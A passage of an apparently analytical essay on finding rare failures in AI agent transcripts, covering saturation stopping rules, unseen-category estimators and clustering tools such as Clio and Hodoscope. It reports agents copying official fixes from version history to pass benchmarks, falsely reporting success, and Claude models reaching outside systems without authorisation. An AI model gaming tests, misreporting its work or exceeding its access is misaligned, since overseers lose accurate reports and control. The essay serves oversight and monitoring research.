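| 19–24 | Ghana | 2 | 107 |
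| 25–30 | Ghana | 2 | 109 |
| 31–36 | Nigeria | 2 | 111 |
| 37–42 | Nigeria | 0 | 111 |
| 43–48 | Nigeria | 1 | 112 |
| 49–54 | Nigeria | 1 | 113 |
| 55–60 | Nigeria | 1 | 114 |

"How Many Interviews Are Enough?" concluded that saturation had mostly occurred by the twelfth interview. This was true of the 36 most widely used codes, 35 of which had appeared by then, but 13 of the other 78, or one in six, had not. A researcher who stopped at the first set of interviews with no new codes would have missed three codes that appeared later.

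The percentages also depend on the total number of interviews. The first twelve interviews contained 92% of the codes found in 30 interviews, but only 88% of those found in 60. Nobody knows what the percentage would be after another 600 interviews.

In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) found a similar long tail in five studies of patients and health care providers, each with 30 to 70 interviews. Researchers had used 90% of each study's codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but the last new code always came in the final interview or shortly before it. Of the codes that first appeared after the 90% point, 44% to 64% occurred in only one interview.

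Interviews are also an easier case than agent transcripts. Guest and colleagues asked everyone the same questions in the same order, and they warn that saturation would otherwise be "a moving target". Each interview therefore gave most codes a chance to appear. Agent runs involve different tasks, and a run without tests cannot contain test tampering. *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) found in simulations that saturation depends more on the average probability of observing a code than on the number of codes. A dozen interviews may well be enough to learn what most people in a group think, but a developer can't use that number to estimate how many transcripts are needed to find a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000.

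### Hearing about a failure and understanding it

Counting codes also doesn't measure how well the researcher understands them. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) examined 25 interviews with patients of an HIV clinic in Atlanta. The first interview produced 53% of the 45 codes, and the first nine produced 91%. The researchers call this code saturation, the point at which they had heard nearly all the issues.

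They then traced nine important codes through all 25 interviews and noted each new aspect. They had a full picture of concrete matters, such as travel and waiting times, by the ninth interview. But they were still learning new things about HIV stigma in interview 24, and about patients' sense of responsibility for their health in the last one. Abstract codes also tended to appear later. All four codes they added after the ninth interview were abstract, including "systemic apathy".

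A developer whose list includes "reports success falsely" is in a similar position. The developer knows the failure exists but may not know whether it follows repeated failed repairs, pressure from the user or a misread test result. The fiftieth case might be the first to reveal one of these causes, but a stopping rule that counts categories would treat it as a repeat.

### Can categories run out?

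Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to the idea that themes already exist in the data for an analyst to find. They think meaning comes from a researcher interpreting the data, so new meanings are always possible. The researcher stops after judging that the analysis is good enough for its purpose. They accept that saturation is coherent in research that applies a fixed codebook, but not in their own method, where codes keep changing.

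They also argue that researchers often reach saturation quickly because of the methods they use. Almost anything new can fit under a coarse code. If researchers take their themes from the interview questions, saturation becomes "virtually inevitable", since everyone has answered those questions.

Guest and colleagues had already conceded that they could surely find new themes by going back through the interviews, though they thought this unlikely if the same analysts used the same techniques with the same aims. This is a reasonable defence of saturation as a way to plan interviews. It doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether an agent does anything harmful that isn't on the list, because another analyst might find such behaviour in the same transcripts.

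Braun and Clarke's philosophical objection, like their objection to measuring agreement, is weaker for plain facts, such as whether an agent deleted a test. But an analyst can always find another way to sort such events into failure modes, for example by cause after sorting them by action. The complaint about coarse codes applies even if meanings already exist in the data, and developers can check for coarse codes in a pipeline's records.

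### How AutoTraceGT decides to stop

Lu and colleagues turned saturation into a stopping rule for AutoTraceGT, which repeats these steps:

1. It draws 30 transcripts at random from those it has not yet used.
2. For open coding, a language model reads each transcript in pieces of 50 messages, carrying a short memo from one piece to the next. It writes labels of two to five words, each with step numbers and a quotation.
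3. For axial coding, a model groups the labels from all 30 transcripts into categories, defines them, and records how they are related. It puts labels that fit nowhere on a separate list.
4. A manager model compares the new categories with the codebook so far. It can add a category, merge it into an existing one, split a category or flag a problem. It also confirms, extends, adds or contradicts relations between categories.
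5. The system stops once additions have made up less than 20% of the manager's actions in two consecutive rounds.

A last step then arranges the categories into a theory of why the agents succeed or fail.

With GPT-5-mini, building a codebook until no new categories appeared took three batches (about 90 transcripts) for customer-service runs, four (about 120) for web browsing and six (about 180) for software engineering. Each codebook cost less than $2.

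The rule allows the system to stop while it is still finding new categories. If the manager took 40 actions in each of two rounds and seven in each round were additions, the rate would be 17.5%, and the system would stop just after adding 14 categories. In 12 software-engineering runs, the rate in the last round was usually lower, with a median of 5.6% and a maximum of 16.7%.

Lu and colleagues chose the 20% threshold partly because it was the smallest value that let every dataset finish with a reasonable amount of computing. Tightening it to 10% in the software-engineering runs made GPT-4.1-mini process an average of seven more batches, or about 210 more transcripts.

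Interviewers often use a rule that sounds stricter. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of student placements in Australian aged-care homes, follows a method by Guest, Namey and Chen. The method divides the number of new codes in each run of interviews by the number of codes in an initial set, and the usual threshold is 5%. With 20 codes in the initial set, that allows one new code per run. AutoTraceGT divides by the number of actions the manager takes, so the two percentages aren't comparable. Its rate can also fall while the number of new categories holds steady, because a larger codebook gives the manager more relations to confirm, which increases the number of actions.

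The stopping rule may never have applied to two of the codebooks that Lu and colleagues compared with experts' lists. GAIA and WebShop had only 50 transcripts each, enough for one batch of 30 and one of 20. Because the codebook starts empty, nearly everything in the first round has to be an addition, so two quiet rounds were impossible. Unless the team used smaller batches for these collections, it stopped because the transcripts ran out.

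### Does merging create the saturation?

Lu and colleagues told the manager model to merge a new category into an existing one whenever the two were compatible. A model with this instruction will add fewer categories, so the system might stop adding them however varied the transcripts are.

Their test without this instruction is also relevant to the suspicion. The new prompt put an equal burden on adding and merging categories, and they switched off the stopping rule so that the analysis would continue. The test produced 26 categories instead of 20, but the average addition rate rose only from 0.125 to 0.129, and the analysis still met the stopping rule.

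The low addition rate therefore doesn't seem to come from the instruction. The bigger problem is that both codebooks passed the saturation test although one had 30% more categories. The rate can stay the same while the number of categories rises, provided that the manager also takes more actions of other kinds. Passing the test is therefore poor evidence that the codebook contains every kind of failure in the transcripts. Some of the difference in size could be chance, since this was a single comparison and the six analyses that varied only the prompt's wording and the transcript order produced between 16 and 20 categories.

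The neutral prompt also set no limit on how much the manager could merge. Lu and colleagues publish the history of one category, "edit application errors", from a software-engineering codebook. The category began with nine cases in which the software rejected an agent's edit or the edit immediately broke the code. Over the next nine versions, the manager merged ten proposed categories into it, and it grew to 84 cases.

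Several of the ten were plainly duplicates, such as "syntax-breaking edits". The manager also merged "misdirected-or-speculative-editing", on the grounds that such edits cause the same kind of breakage. A developer might disagree, because an agent that guesses at a fix needs different help from one that gets the indentation wrong. The merge still counted towards saturation, as Braun and Clarke would expect of a coarse code.

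### What 120 transcripts can miss

Suppose a developer stops after four batches, or 120 random transcripts, as AutoTraceGT did with web browsing. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of all runs, the chance that none of n transcripts contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it occurs in one run out of 100, the chance that none of the 120 transcripts contains it is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 120 transcripts contain no case | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
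|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 runs | 0.2% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 runs | 30% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 89% | 2,995 |

If an agent had ten independent failure modes that each occurred in 1% of runs, the chance that all ten appeared in the sample would be about 3%.

Squire and colleagues describe a similar calculation that Galvin proposed for planning interviews. They note that to use it, researchers must already know what the themes are and how common they are. A developer looking for unknown failures knows neither, but can still calculate which failure rates are unlikely given the sample.

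One case may not be enough to produce a new category either. A behaviour with a rate of one in 100 has a 36% chance of occurring exactly once in 120 transcripts, and its label could then end up on AutoTraceGT's list of labels that fit no category. Two rounds without new categories add little reassurance, because a behaviour this rare has a 55% chance of being absent from any given 60 transcripts.

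The rule of three gives a quick upper limit for a behaviour that never appeared. If n random transcripts contain no case, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To derive this, we look for the rate at which a sample with no cases would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 120 transcripts, the limit is 2.5%. In a product with 100,000 runs a day, that would allow up to 2,500 cases daily. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the developer would need 3,000 transcripts without a case.

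This assumes that the model reading the transcripts detects every case. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 5%. The rule also covers only one specified behaviour at a time. If an agent had 100 different failures, each in one run out of 1,000, together they could affect nearly 10% of runs, yet a sample of 120 runs would miss about 89 of them.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

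Ecologists counting species have a similar problem, because a survey of a forest will miss some of the rare ones. They estimate the number of species they missed from the number they saw only once or twice.

Suppose an analyst reads 120 failed runs, assigns one failure mode to each, and ends up with 20 modes. Eight of these occurred once, four occurred twice, and the other eight account for the remaining 104 runs.

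The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will belong to a category nobody has seen:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of categories that occurred once and n is the number of observations. In the example, f₁/n is 8/120, or 6.7%. Removing one run from the sample shows why this works. The run's failure mode would be new to someone who had read the other 119 only if that mode occurred once in the sample, which is true of eight of the 120 runs.

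Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, estimates the number of categories instead:

total ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

S is the number of categories observed and f₂ is the number that occurred twice. The example gives 20 + 64/8 = 28, so about eight failure modes are missing. The reasoning is that if many categories turned up once and few turned up twice, there are probably many others that didn't turn up at all. Chao1 is best read as a minimum, because a sample of 120 contains almost no trace of failures that occur once in 100,000 runs.

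By these estimates, the analyst's list includes only 71% of the kinds of failure, but those kinds account for about 93% of all failures. That could satisfy a developer trying to reduce the overall error rate, but the eight missing kinds matter more to someone looking for unknown failures.

### How merging hides the missing categories

Both estimates depend heavily on the categories that occurred once, which are the easiest to merge into others. Suppose a manager model merges six of the eight into common categories. The 120 runs now fall into 14 categories, of which two occurred once and four twice. The Good-Turing estimate drops from 6.7% to 2/120, or 1.7%. Chao1 gives 14 + 4/8 = 14.5, so the list now appears to be 97% complete, although nobody has read another transcript.

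The lower figures would be right if all six merges joined different wordings of the same failure. Splitting one failure into several categories creates false one-offs and makes the list look less complete than it is. But a policy of merging first favours the opposite error, in which distinct failures are combined and the list looks more complete than it is. A new and rare failure is especially likely to be merged into a familiar category, because a single case gives the manager little evidence that the failure is distinct.

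Lu and colleagues tried a version of AutoTraceGT that used the existing codebook to help choose the next transcripts, and report that it reached about 0.99 "Chao1 coverage". They don't define the term, but it is presumably the number of categories found divided by the Chao1 total. This version also produced fewer low-frequency categories, which would raise the score whether the sampling had found more cases of each behaviour or the manager had merged rare categories.

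Choosing transcripts based on the codebook is also closer to what Glaser and Strauss had in mind, but it took longer to converge than random sampling. Lu and colleagues kept random sampling as the default, and it reached saturation in the fewest batches. They found no sampling policy consistently better, and the final codebooks were similar in size. Still, early saturation is a doubtful advantage when looking for rare failures, because a method that kept drawing similar transcripts would also saturate quickly.

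Clustering can make the estimates useless. If an analyst sets a minimum cluster size of ten, no cluster can contain a single case, so both formulas imply that nothing is missing, whatever the data. If the analyst uses the raw labels instead, the Good-Turing estimate would approach 100%, because a model rarely words two labels identically and nearly every label would occur once. To get a meaningful figure, an analyst has to read the labels that occur once, decide which are duplicates, and count the rest before any software merges them.

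### Saturated for which sample, prompt and level of detail

A codebook is saturated only for a particular sample, prompt and level of detail. In the Nigerian interviews, for example, Guest and colleagues had to add two codes for women on a college campus who did similar work to the others but typically didn't call themselves sex workers. For agents, a new model or kind of task could make a much larger difference, which estimates from old transcripts would not predict.

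The prompt limits which categories can appear. If a pipeline records what the user requested, it can stop producing new categories without having captured a single failure. If it records only one mistake per run, it could omit the exposed password from every one of 10,000 runs like the billing example, and the lack of new categories would make the list look complete. A blind spot in the model reading the transcripts has the same effect, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their codebooks can inherit such blind spots.

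*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the appearance of new categories depends on their level of detail. Gao and colleagues built a taxonomy from 565 descriptions of agents' behaviour in research papers, with 10 broad actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrow categories. They had a language model apply it to descriptions they had held back. No new broad actions appeared, and the new sub-actions were only minor variations on existing ones. They concluded that the taxonomy had reached initial saturation for actions and was close to it for sub-actions, but they didn't expect saturation for the narrow categories.

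The result for broad actions was predictable because Gao and colleagues started from an existing theory of what agents do, with headings such as planning, reasoning and retrieval, and almost any behaviour fits under one of these. Rewriting a test so that it passes could go under "executing" without requiring a new broad action. A developer would need a much narrower category to notice it, and the list of narrow categories was still growing.

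Stating these limits makes a developer's claim of saturation more informative. For example, a report could state that 120 random web-browsing runs, coded with a published prompt, produced 20 failure modes, three of which first appeared in the last 60 runs. It could add that any particular behaviour occurring in more than 2.5% of such runs would very probably have appeared at least once, although the model coding the runs might have missed it.

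## Which failures clustering tends to miss

A random sample may contain no cases of a rare failure, but a pipeline can also lose cases that were sampled. Suppose that in five of 100,000 runs, an agent couldn't transfer a customer database directly to a new server, so it uploaded the database to a public file-sharing site and downloaded it from there. The data arrived intact, but strangers could have copied it from the site, and no one at the company had thought to look for this kind of mistake.

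### Five runs in a cluster of 400

The summary of such a run might be "The agent moved a database to a new server after a direct transfer failed." This is accurate, but it leaves out the upload, so no later step can separate the run from an ordinary transfer.

Tamkin and colleagues found that when Clio's summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, they usually kept the more harmful ones. Reviewers judged 98% of summaries accurate for conversations that safety systems had flagged, compared with 93% for random ones. But a model can prioritise harmful details only if it identifies them as harmful. *Hodoscope* describes an agent that was supposed to fix a bug but instead looked up the official fix in the project's version history. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 this action and asked whether anything was suspicious, it called the action "a routine investigation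 step". It identified the cheating only after they had described the trick. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it matters because clustering is supposed to find unfamiliar tricks.

Even if all five summaries mention the public site, k-means may group them with ordinary transfers. For example, if 395 ordinary transfers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10 and the five uploads sit together at 25, k-means with k = 2 doesn't isolate the uploads. Giving them their own cluster leaves a sum of squared distances of about 3,292, while splitting the ordinary transfers near 5.5 and grouping the uploads with the upper part leaves about 2,295. With k = 3, the uploads get their own cluster. But in a real dataset, splitting another large group could often reduce the sum more, so raising k doesn't guarantee that rare cases get their own clusters.

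HDBSCAN is better at keeping distant points apart, but it may leave them out of every cluster. With a minimum cluster size of ten, five uploads can't form a cluster, so the algorithm leaves them unassigned. In the PROBELLM study, the algorithm left roughly a third to a half of all cases unassigned. If 40,000 of the 100,000 runs were unassigned, an analyst who read 200 of those 40,000 at random would have a 2.5% chance of finding an upload.

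Reading the least typical runs first may not help much. Dar looked for such runs from four agents that were judging a code scanner's warnings. The runs it found mostly involved unusual files, such as tests and templates, and most ended in a correct verdict.

Clio's privacy minimums can also remove a cluster after it has formed if it contains too few conversations or accounts. The account minimum could delete even a failure that appeared in five hundred uploads if they all came from one customer's account, perhaps because only that customer's servers blocked direct transfers. Clio's safety runs avoid this problem because they keep small clusters.

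Finally, the model that names a cluster reads only some of its members. Suppose the five uploads share a cluster with 395 ordinary transfers, and the model receives 20 summaries chosen at random. The chance that none of the 20 describes an upload is

(380/400) × (379/399) × (378/398) × (377/397) × (376/396) ≈ 0.77

Each fraction is the chance that the next upload falls outside the 20, given that the previous ones did. Clio's naming model receives 50 summaries, which lowers the chance that every upload is left out to 51%. But a single upload among 20 or 50 summaries probably wouldn't change the name, and the chance that 20 summaries include two or more uploads is about 2%. The simplest version of Taxi chooses its examples from near the cluster's centre, so unusual members have almost no chance of influencing the name.

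These losses compound. If each summary has only a 50% chance of mentioning the upload, the chance that none of the summaries given to the naming model mentions an upload rises from 77% to 88%.

A failure that first occurs after the clusters are built is also easy to miss. The simple version of Taxi assigns every new step to the nearest existing cluster centre. If agents began uploading databases next month, the analyst might see only that the file-transfer cluster had grown slightly. Dar acknowledges that an old taxonomy can impose outdated categories on new behaviour.

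### Searching for rare failures directly

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is "not useful" for finding rare behaviour, even behaviour that could do great harm, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They call this a fundamental limitation, unlike faulty summaries or poor cluster names, which better models and prompts might fix. They also say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, because errors in the pipeline or deliberate disguise could hide it. An analyst who finds no cluster about public uploads therefore has little evidence that none occurred.

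Developers who know what a rare failure looks like can search for it without clustering. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

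Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have been online. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set later, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

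Four incidents among 481 million transcripts are far too few to form their own cluster in a pipeline like Clio. The scan worked because Anthropic already knew what to look for. A similar search for the addresses of file-sharing sites would find the five database uploads, but only if someone thought to run it.

### Failures that users don't point out

Common failures can also escape notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The model flagged a failure in 62,557 of them. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

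"Invisible" here means that the user gave no overt sign of a problem, even if the mistake is obvious in the text. Two common types are the "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a wrong answer that the model stated confidently, and the "silent mismatch", in which the model answers a different question from the one the user meant. A developer who clustered only conversations containing complaints would miss about four fifths of the failures. A pipeline that checked every conversation for mistakes by the assistant could find many more, if the summarising model could recognise them.

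That condition is harder to meet with newer models. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their labelling models were much more capable than the chatbots they assessed. A developer monitoring its most capable model doesn't have that advantage. If the summarising model would make the same mistake as the monitored model, it will describe the wrong answer as help that the user received.

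The labels may also be less reliable than they first appear. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the transcripts directly, they agreed on whether and how visibly a conversation had failed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa was 0.84 when both models worked from the same short report instead of the transcripts. That report listed signals, such as user frustration, that three models had already tagged. The lower figure is the better guide to how far separate readings of a conversation agree.

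The 79% also depends on conversation length. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to complain. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible.

Potts and Sudhof checked whether the pattern still held by having four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the single messages. Failures were much less common. Most were still invisible, but this was nearly inevitable because no user was there to reply. The drop in failures is more informative, although Opus 4.6 was both one of the models tested and the study's chosen labeller.

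Only ten conversations fell into a category for failures with no identifiable signs, which Potts and Sudhof take as evidence that they have few blind spots. But the labelling model could put a conversation in that category only if it had already flagged a possible failure, so any failures it wrongly labelled as successes don't appear in any failure category.

### When the report and the files disagree

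Some failures are hard to recognise from a transcript alone. Suppose an agent reports that its program was 91% accurate, but the results file gives 84%. If the agent never printed the file's contents, nothing in the transcript contradicts the report.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied failures in agents that carry out research projects from initial idea to written report. It tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks based on published papers, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Experts examined the logs, code, data and reports, and developed a list of 45 failure patterns. Many of these patterns left no trace in the report. For example, an agent might describe a method that its logs showed it had never run.

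The researchers then compared two automated judges with expert labels on 50 of the runs. One was a language model that read the transcript in a single call. The other was an agent that could also open the code, logs and data files.

| | Transcript only | Agent with access to files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Cohen's kappa with experts | 0.53 | 0.75 |

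Fei and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the files to detect failures that the transcript doesn't reveal. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from file access. The judge with file access also worked through a detailed rubric, followed nine rules based on earlier mistakes, and had to redo analyses that failed an automatic quality check. A fairer comparison would have given the same agent the same instructions with and without the files.

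Going by the published accuracy, precision and recall, an average run showed about 11 of the 45 patterns. A pipeline that records one mistake per run would discard most of them, and might tend to keep those easiest to see in the transcript. Clustering the file-reading agent's findings instead would help, but the developer would have to save every run's files and pay for an agent to inspect them.

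### Patterns across many transcripts

Clustering works best when separate transcripts look harmless but resemble each other. The network of accounts requesting search-engine keywords was one of three such cases that Clio found. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the third, staff discovered from several accounts' traffic that someone was reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of these operations varied their wording enough to evade simple text matching, but Clio still grouped them by meaning.

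Clustering can reveal a harmful operation only if its parts resemble each other. Someone who split such an operation into unrelated requests about chemistry, shipping and laboratory equipment would produce conversations in different clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss misuse spread subtly across requests to different models. Grouping conversations by account could reveal some of these operations, but not those split across several accounts or AI companies.

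Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Staff could find these topics without guessing them in advance, by reading the clusters where the two measures disagreed. This comparison would not have revealed a harmful topic that both the classifiers and the scoring model treated as harmless.

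Dar reports five more successes with Taxi, whose developer, Rival, published the report. He calls the accounts anecdotal. Three concern faulty tools or software environments: a search tool wrongly reported that valid searches had no matches, agents repeatedly tried to use a program that wasn't installed, and a revoked credential caused failures across many runs. The other two concern the agents' conduct. Some investigated material outside the limits a user had set, and others rediscovered the same unchanging fact about the company's infrastructure on every run.

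Most of these cases came from the simple version of Taxi, which is encouraging because that method uses few resources. The search-tool fault is the most persuasive case, since the agents often worked around it and finished their tasks, so success rates didn't reveal it. A simple count of error messages might have worked as well for the revoked credential and the missing program. Dar doesn't report how many clusters people had to read to find these five problems, or how many leads revealed no problem.

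All five problems were repetitive, and most of the evidence for them was in single steps. Taxi's results therefore give little reason to expect it to find the five database uploads, or a deception that is apparent only when someone compares two distant steps.

### Comparing one group of agents with another

Even a good clustering leaves the analyst with thousands of clusters and no indication of which to read first. *Hodoscope* (the name of both the paper and its software) addresses this by looking for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark, or one model on different tasks. The method has four steps:

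1. A language model describes each action in two lines of about ten words, one on what the agent did and one on why. It omits names specific to the project.
2. The software embeds the descriptions and places them on a flat map with t-SNE, a program that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. At each point p on the map, it estimates how densely each group's actions are packed, then calculates Δ(p) = f(p) − g(p). Here f is the density of the group under study and g is the average density of the other groups.
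4. It lists actions for a person to review, starting where Δ is highest. Each later choice multiplies a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already on the list, so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading near-duplicates.

This procedure found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its designers have removed from software libraries. The designers had left the version history in place, so agents could find the original code and copy it. The model MiniMax-M2.5 did this especially often. Its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% after the maintainers removed the history, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12.5 points each.

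All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the test presumably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of its eight successes and the other models lost two each. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the smaller drops, but reviewers confirmed the flaw itself by reading the agents' actions.

The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to find the first confirmed misbehaviour. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, and runs of iQuest-Coder on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, in which the model could look up the official fixes. They repeated each test ten times on random halves of the data.

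| Order in which actions are read | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density within the group, without comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions as different as possible, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Least typical by HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Share of actions that were misbehaviour* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

Hodoscope needed the fewest actions, or tied for the fewest, on every benchmark. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the misbehaviour was rarest. On the other two, the agent looked through version histories so often that reading its most common kinds of action worked almost as well. Choosing actions that differed as much as possible from one another worked worse than choosing at random on all three benchmarks, which again suggests that how unusual an action is is a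 poor guide to misconduct.

The HDBSCAN result is weaker evidence about clustering pipelines than it might seem. The researchers clustered the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters, rather than having a reviewer read named HDBSCAN clusters. However, they used the correct answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each benchmark, an advantage no analyst would have in practice.

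The measure also assumes that reviewers recognise misbehaviour when they see it. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, only about one of the first 20 actions on Hodoscope's list met the researchers' strict definition of cheating. Looking at a version history can be legitimate, so a tired reviewer might make the same mistake as Claude Opus 4.6 and move on. In the case studies, the researchers reviewed the actions themselves and needed less than ten minutes for each discovery.

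Finding one kind of cheating doesn't necessarily make it easier to detect others. Researchers added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of LLM judges looking for cheating. With false alarms held at 5%, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36.3% to 43.7%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. The researchers suggest the examples may have led GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger judge, to focus on those particular tricks.

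Hodoscope shares some of clustering's weaknesses. Its developers say that misbehaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster on the map, so it might well miss the five database uploads. Its advantage also shrinks when every group of runs misbehaves equally often. This limitation is serious because Fei and colleagues found the same failure patterns in all eight of their combinations of model and harness. In Dar's data, four agents all misjudged the same 574 of 2,737 code warnings, when independent errors would have produced about 120 such cases. Nearly half of the 574 came from one software project whose answer key may be wrong, but excluding that project still left 309 cases, compared with an expected 65.

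A developer could compare tasks instead of models, which would help reveal failures that are more common on some tasks than on others. But if every model exaggerated how carefully it had checked its work on every task, no group would stand out.

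## How analysts' and models' expectations shape the findings

Analysts' expectations can shape the categories they find, even though researchers often present automated discovery as a way to find patterns without prior assumptions. Lu and colleagues, for example, describe grounded theory as a method whose categories "emerge from the data itself rather than from prior hypotheses". Gao and colleagues also write that the terms in their taxonomy emerged from the descriptions they collected, but they took their first codebook from an existing theory. Their finished taxonomy includes sub-actions that fit the theory but appear in none of the descriptions. It also separates "learning" from "reflecting", although the papers they drew on often use the two words interchangeably. These categories did not come from the data, though they may be sensible choices for a shared vocabulary.

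The claim is more plausible for a pipeline like Clio, which starts without a codebook. But people still choose the transcripts, the question, the number of clusters and the instructions for naming them before any pattern appears, and they choose which clusters to read afterwards.

### One project's choices

*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a project described on the Alignment Forum, is a useful case because its researchers published their main prompt in full. They took 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini and split each one into the user's turns, the model's thoughts and its responses. A language model read each piece separately and listed 10 to 20 notable aspects of it, called "features". The researchers then embedded and clustered the features, and a model named each cluster. They report 20,000 features, presumably meaning clusters, since there would have been millions of raw descriptions.

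| Choice | What the researchers did | Possible effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Used chat transcripts | Failures that need a long agent run would be scarce |
| Facet question | Asked about one piece of a transcript at a time | A response that contradicts the model's thoughts could look normal |
| Example labels | Gave 23, including "Sycophantic response" and "Displays evaluations awareness" | The model may look for these first |
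| Number of clusters | Made about 20,000 | One behaviour could appear as many separate findings |
| Naming prompt | Asked for the "common theme" of 100 random features in about five words | A mixed cluster would still get a single name |
| Clusters to read | Had a model rate each cluster's interest to a safety researcher | Familiar safety topics would tend to come first |

The prompt included a warning not to rely too much on any one example, but at this scale even a small influence from the examples could create a cluster. Suppose they led the model to label 1% of ordinary responses as sycophantic (flattering the user). That would produce 1,000 similarly worded labels, enough to form a distinct sycophancy cluster even if none of Gemini's responses were sycophantic.

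The researchers highlight three behaviours in Gemini's thoughts. In the first, the model considers whether a scenario is real or a roleplay, which is close to several of the examples in the prompt, including "Roleplaying", "Very realistic", "Very fictional" and evaluation awareness (signs that a model suspects a test). In the second, the model gets stuck in infinite loops, which loosely resembles the examples about backtracking and disjointed thoughts. The third, awareness of how many tokens it can generate, resembles none of the examples, so it is better evidence that the method can find things nobody suggested. The other two may be just as real, but the researchers would have to repeat the analysis without those examples to find out how much the prompt contributed.

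The prompt also called for "novel or surprising" behaviours, and which behaviours a model labels that way depends on its expectations. A model that treats confident, unchecked answers as normal will probably not list them. Another instruction was to avoid features that would apply to only a few examples. Because the model saw one piece of one transcript at a time, it had to guess how common a feature was, and it might have reduced "uploads a customer database to a public site" to "transfers files".

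The researchers had a model score the clusters from 1 to 100, ten at a time, for how much they would interest safety researchers. They left out clusters that could reveal user information or that described idiosyncratic parts of Gemini's thoughts. They then published 45 clusters, about 0.2% of the total, taking equal numbers from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Including the middle and bottom was good practice because it lets readers see some of the clusters that ranked lower. But the model's scores presumably reflect what safety researchers have already written about, which is a poor guide to failures they don't know exist.

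The researchers call the project exploratory and preliminary, and say they did not compare it with other methods. This is a fair defence of their claim that many of the clusters describe interesting behaviour. A prompt that asks for surprises is a reasonable way to propose categories, but it would be a poor way to learn what Gemini usually does, and the top-ranked clusters provide little evidence of that.

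### Trying to keep expectations out

*The Collaboration Tax* took more precautions. It used a neutral prompt to describe failed conversations and banned nine generic words from the cluster names, including "verify", "share" and "communicate". The ban was meant to stop the naming model from giving different failures the same vague label.

The ban seems to have changed the wording of the names more than their meaning. Ten of the sixteen names still refer to a failure to confirm, check, validate or verify something, and one of them, "failed to verify triangle existence", contains a banned word. These ten clusters appear in all four stages that the researchers used to sort their themes. They may describe ten distinct problems, as the researchers assumed, or one widespread failure to check, which the ban made harder to see.

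The number of clusters also reflects an assumption. The researchers chose sixteen because it was the smallest number at which every cluster came mostly from one family of tasks. Under this rule, a failure that was equally common in spatial puzzles and scheduling problems could not have had its own cluster. The four stages came from a theory of conversation that Clark and Brennan published in 1991, not from the clustering, though the theory may well suit these failures.

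### Bias as an error or as part of the method

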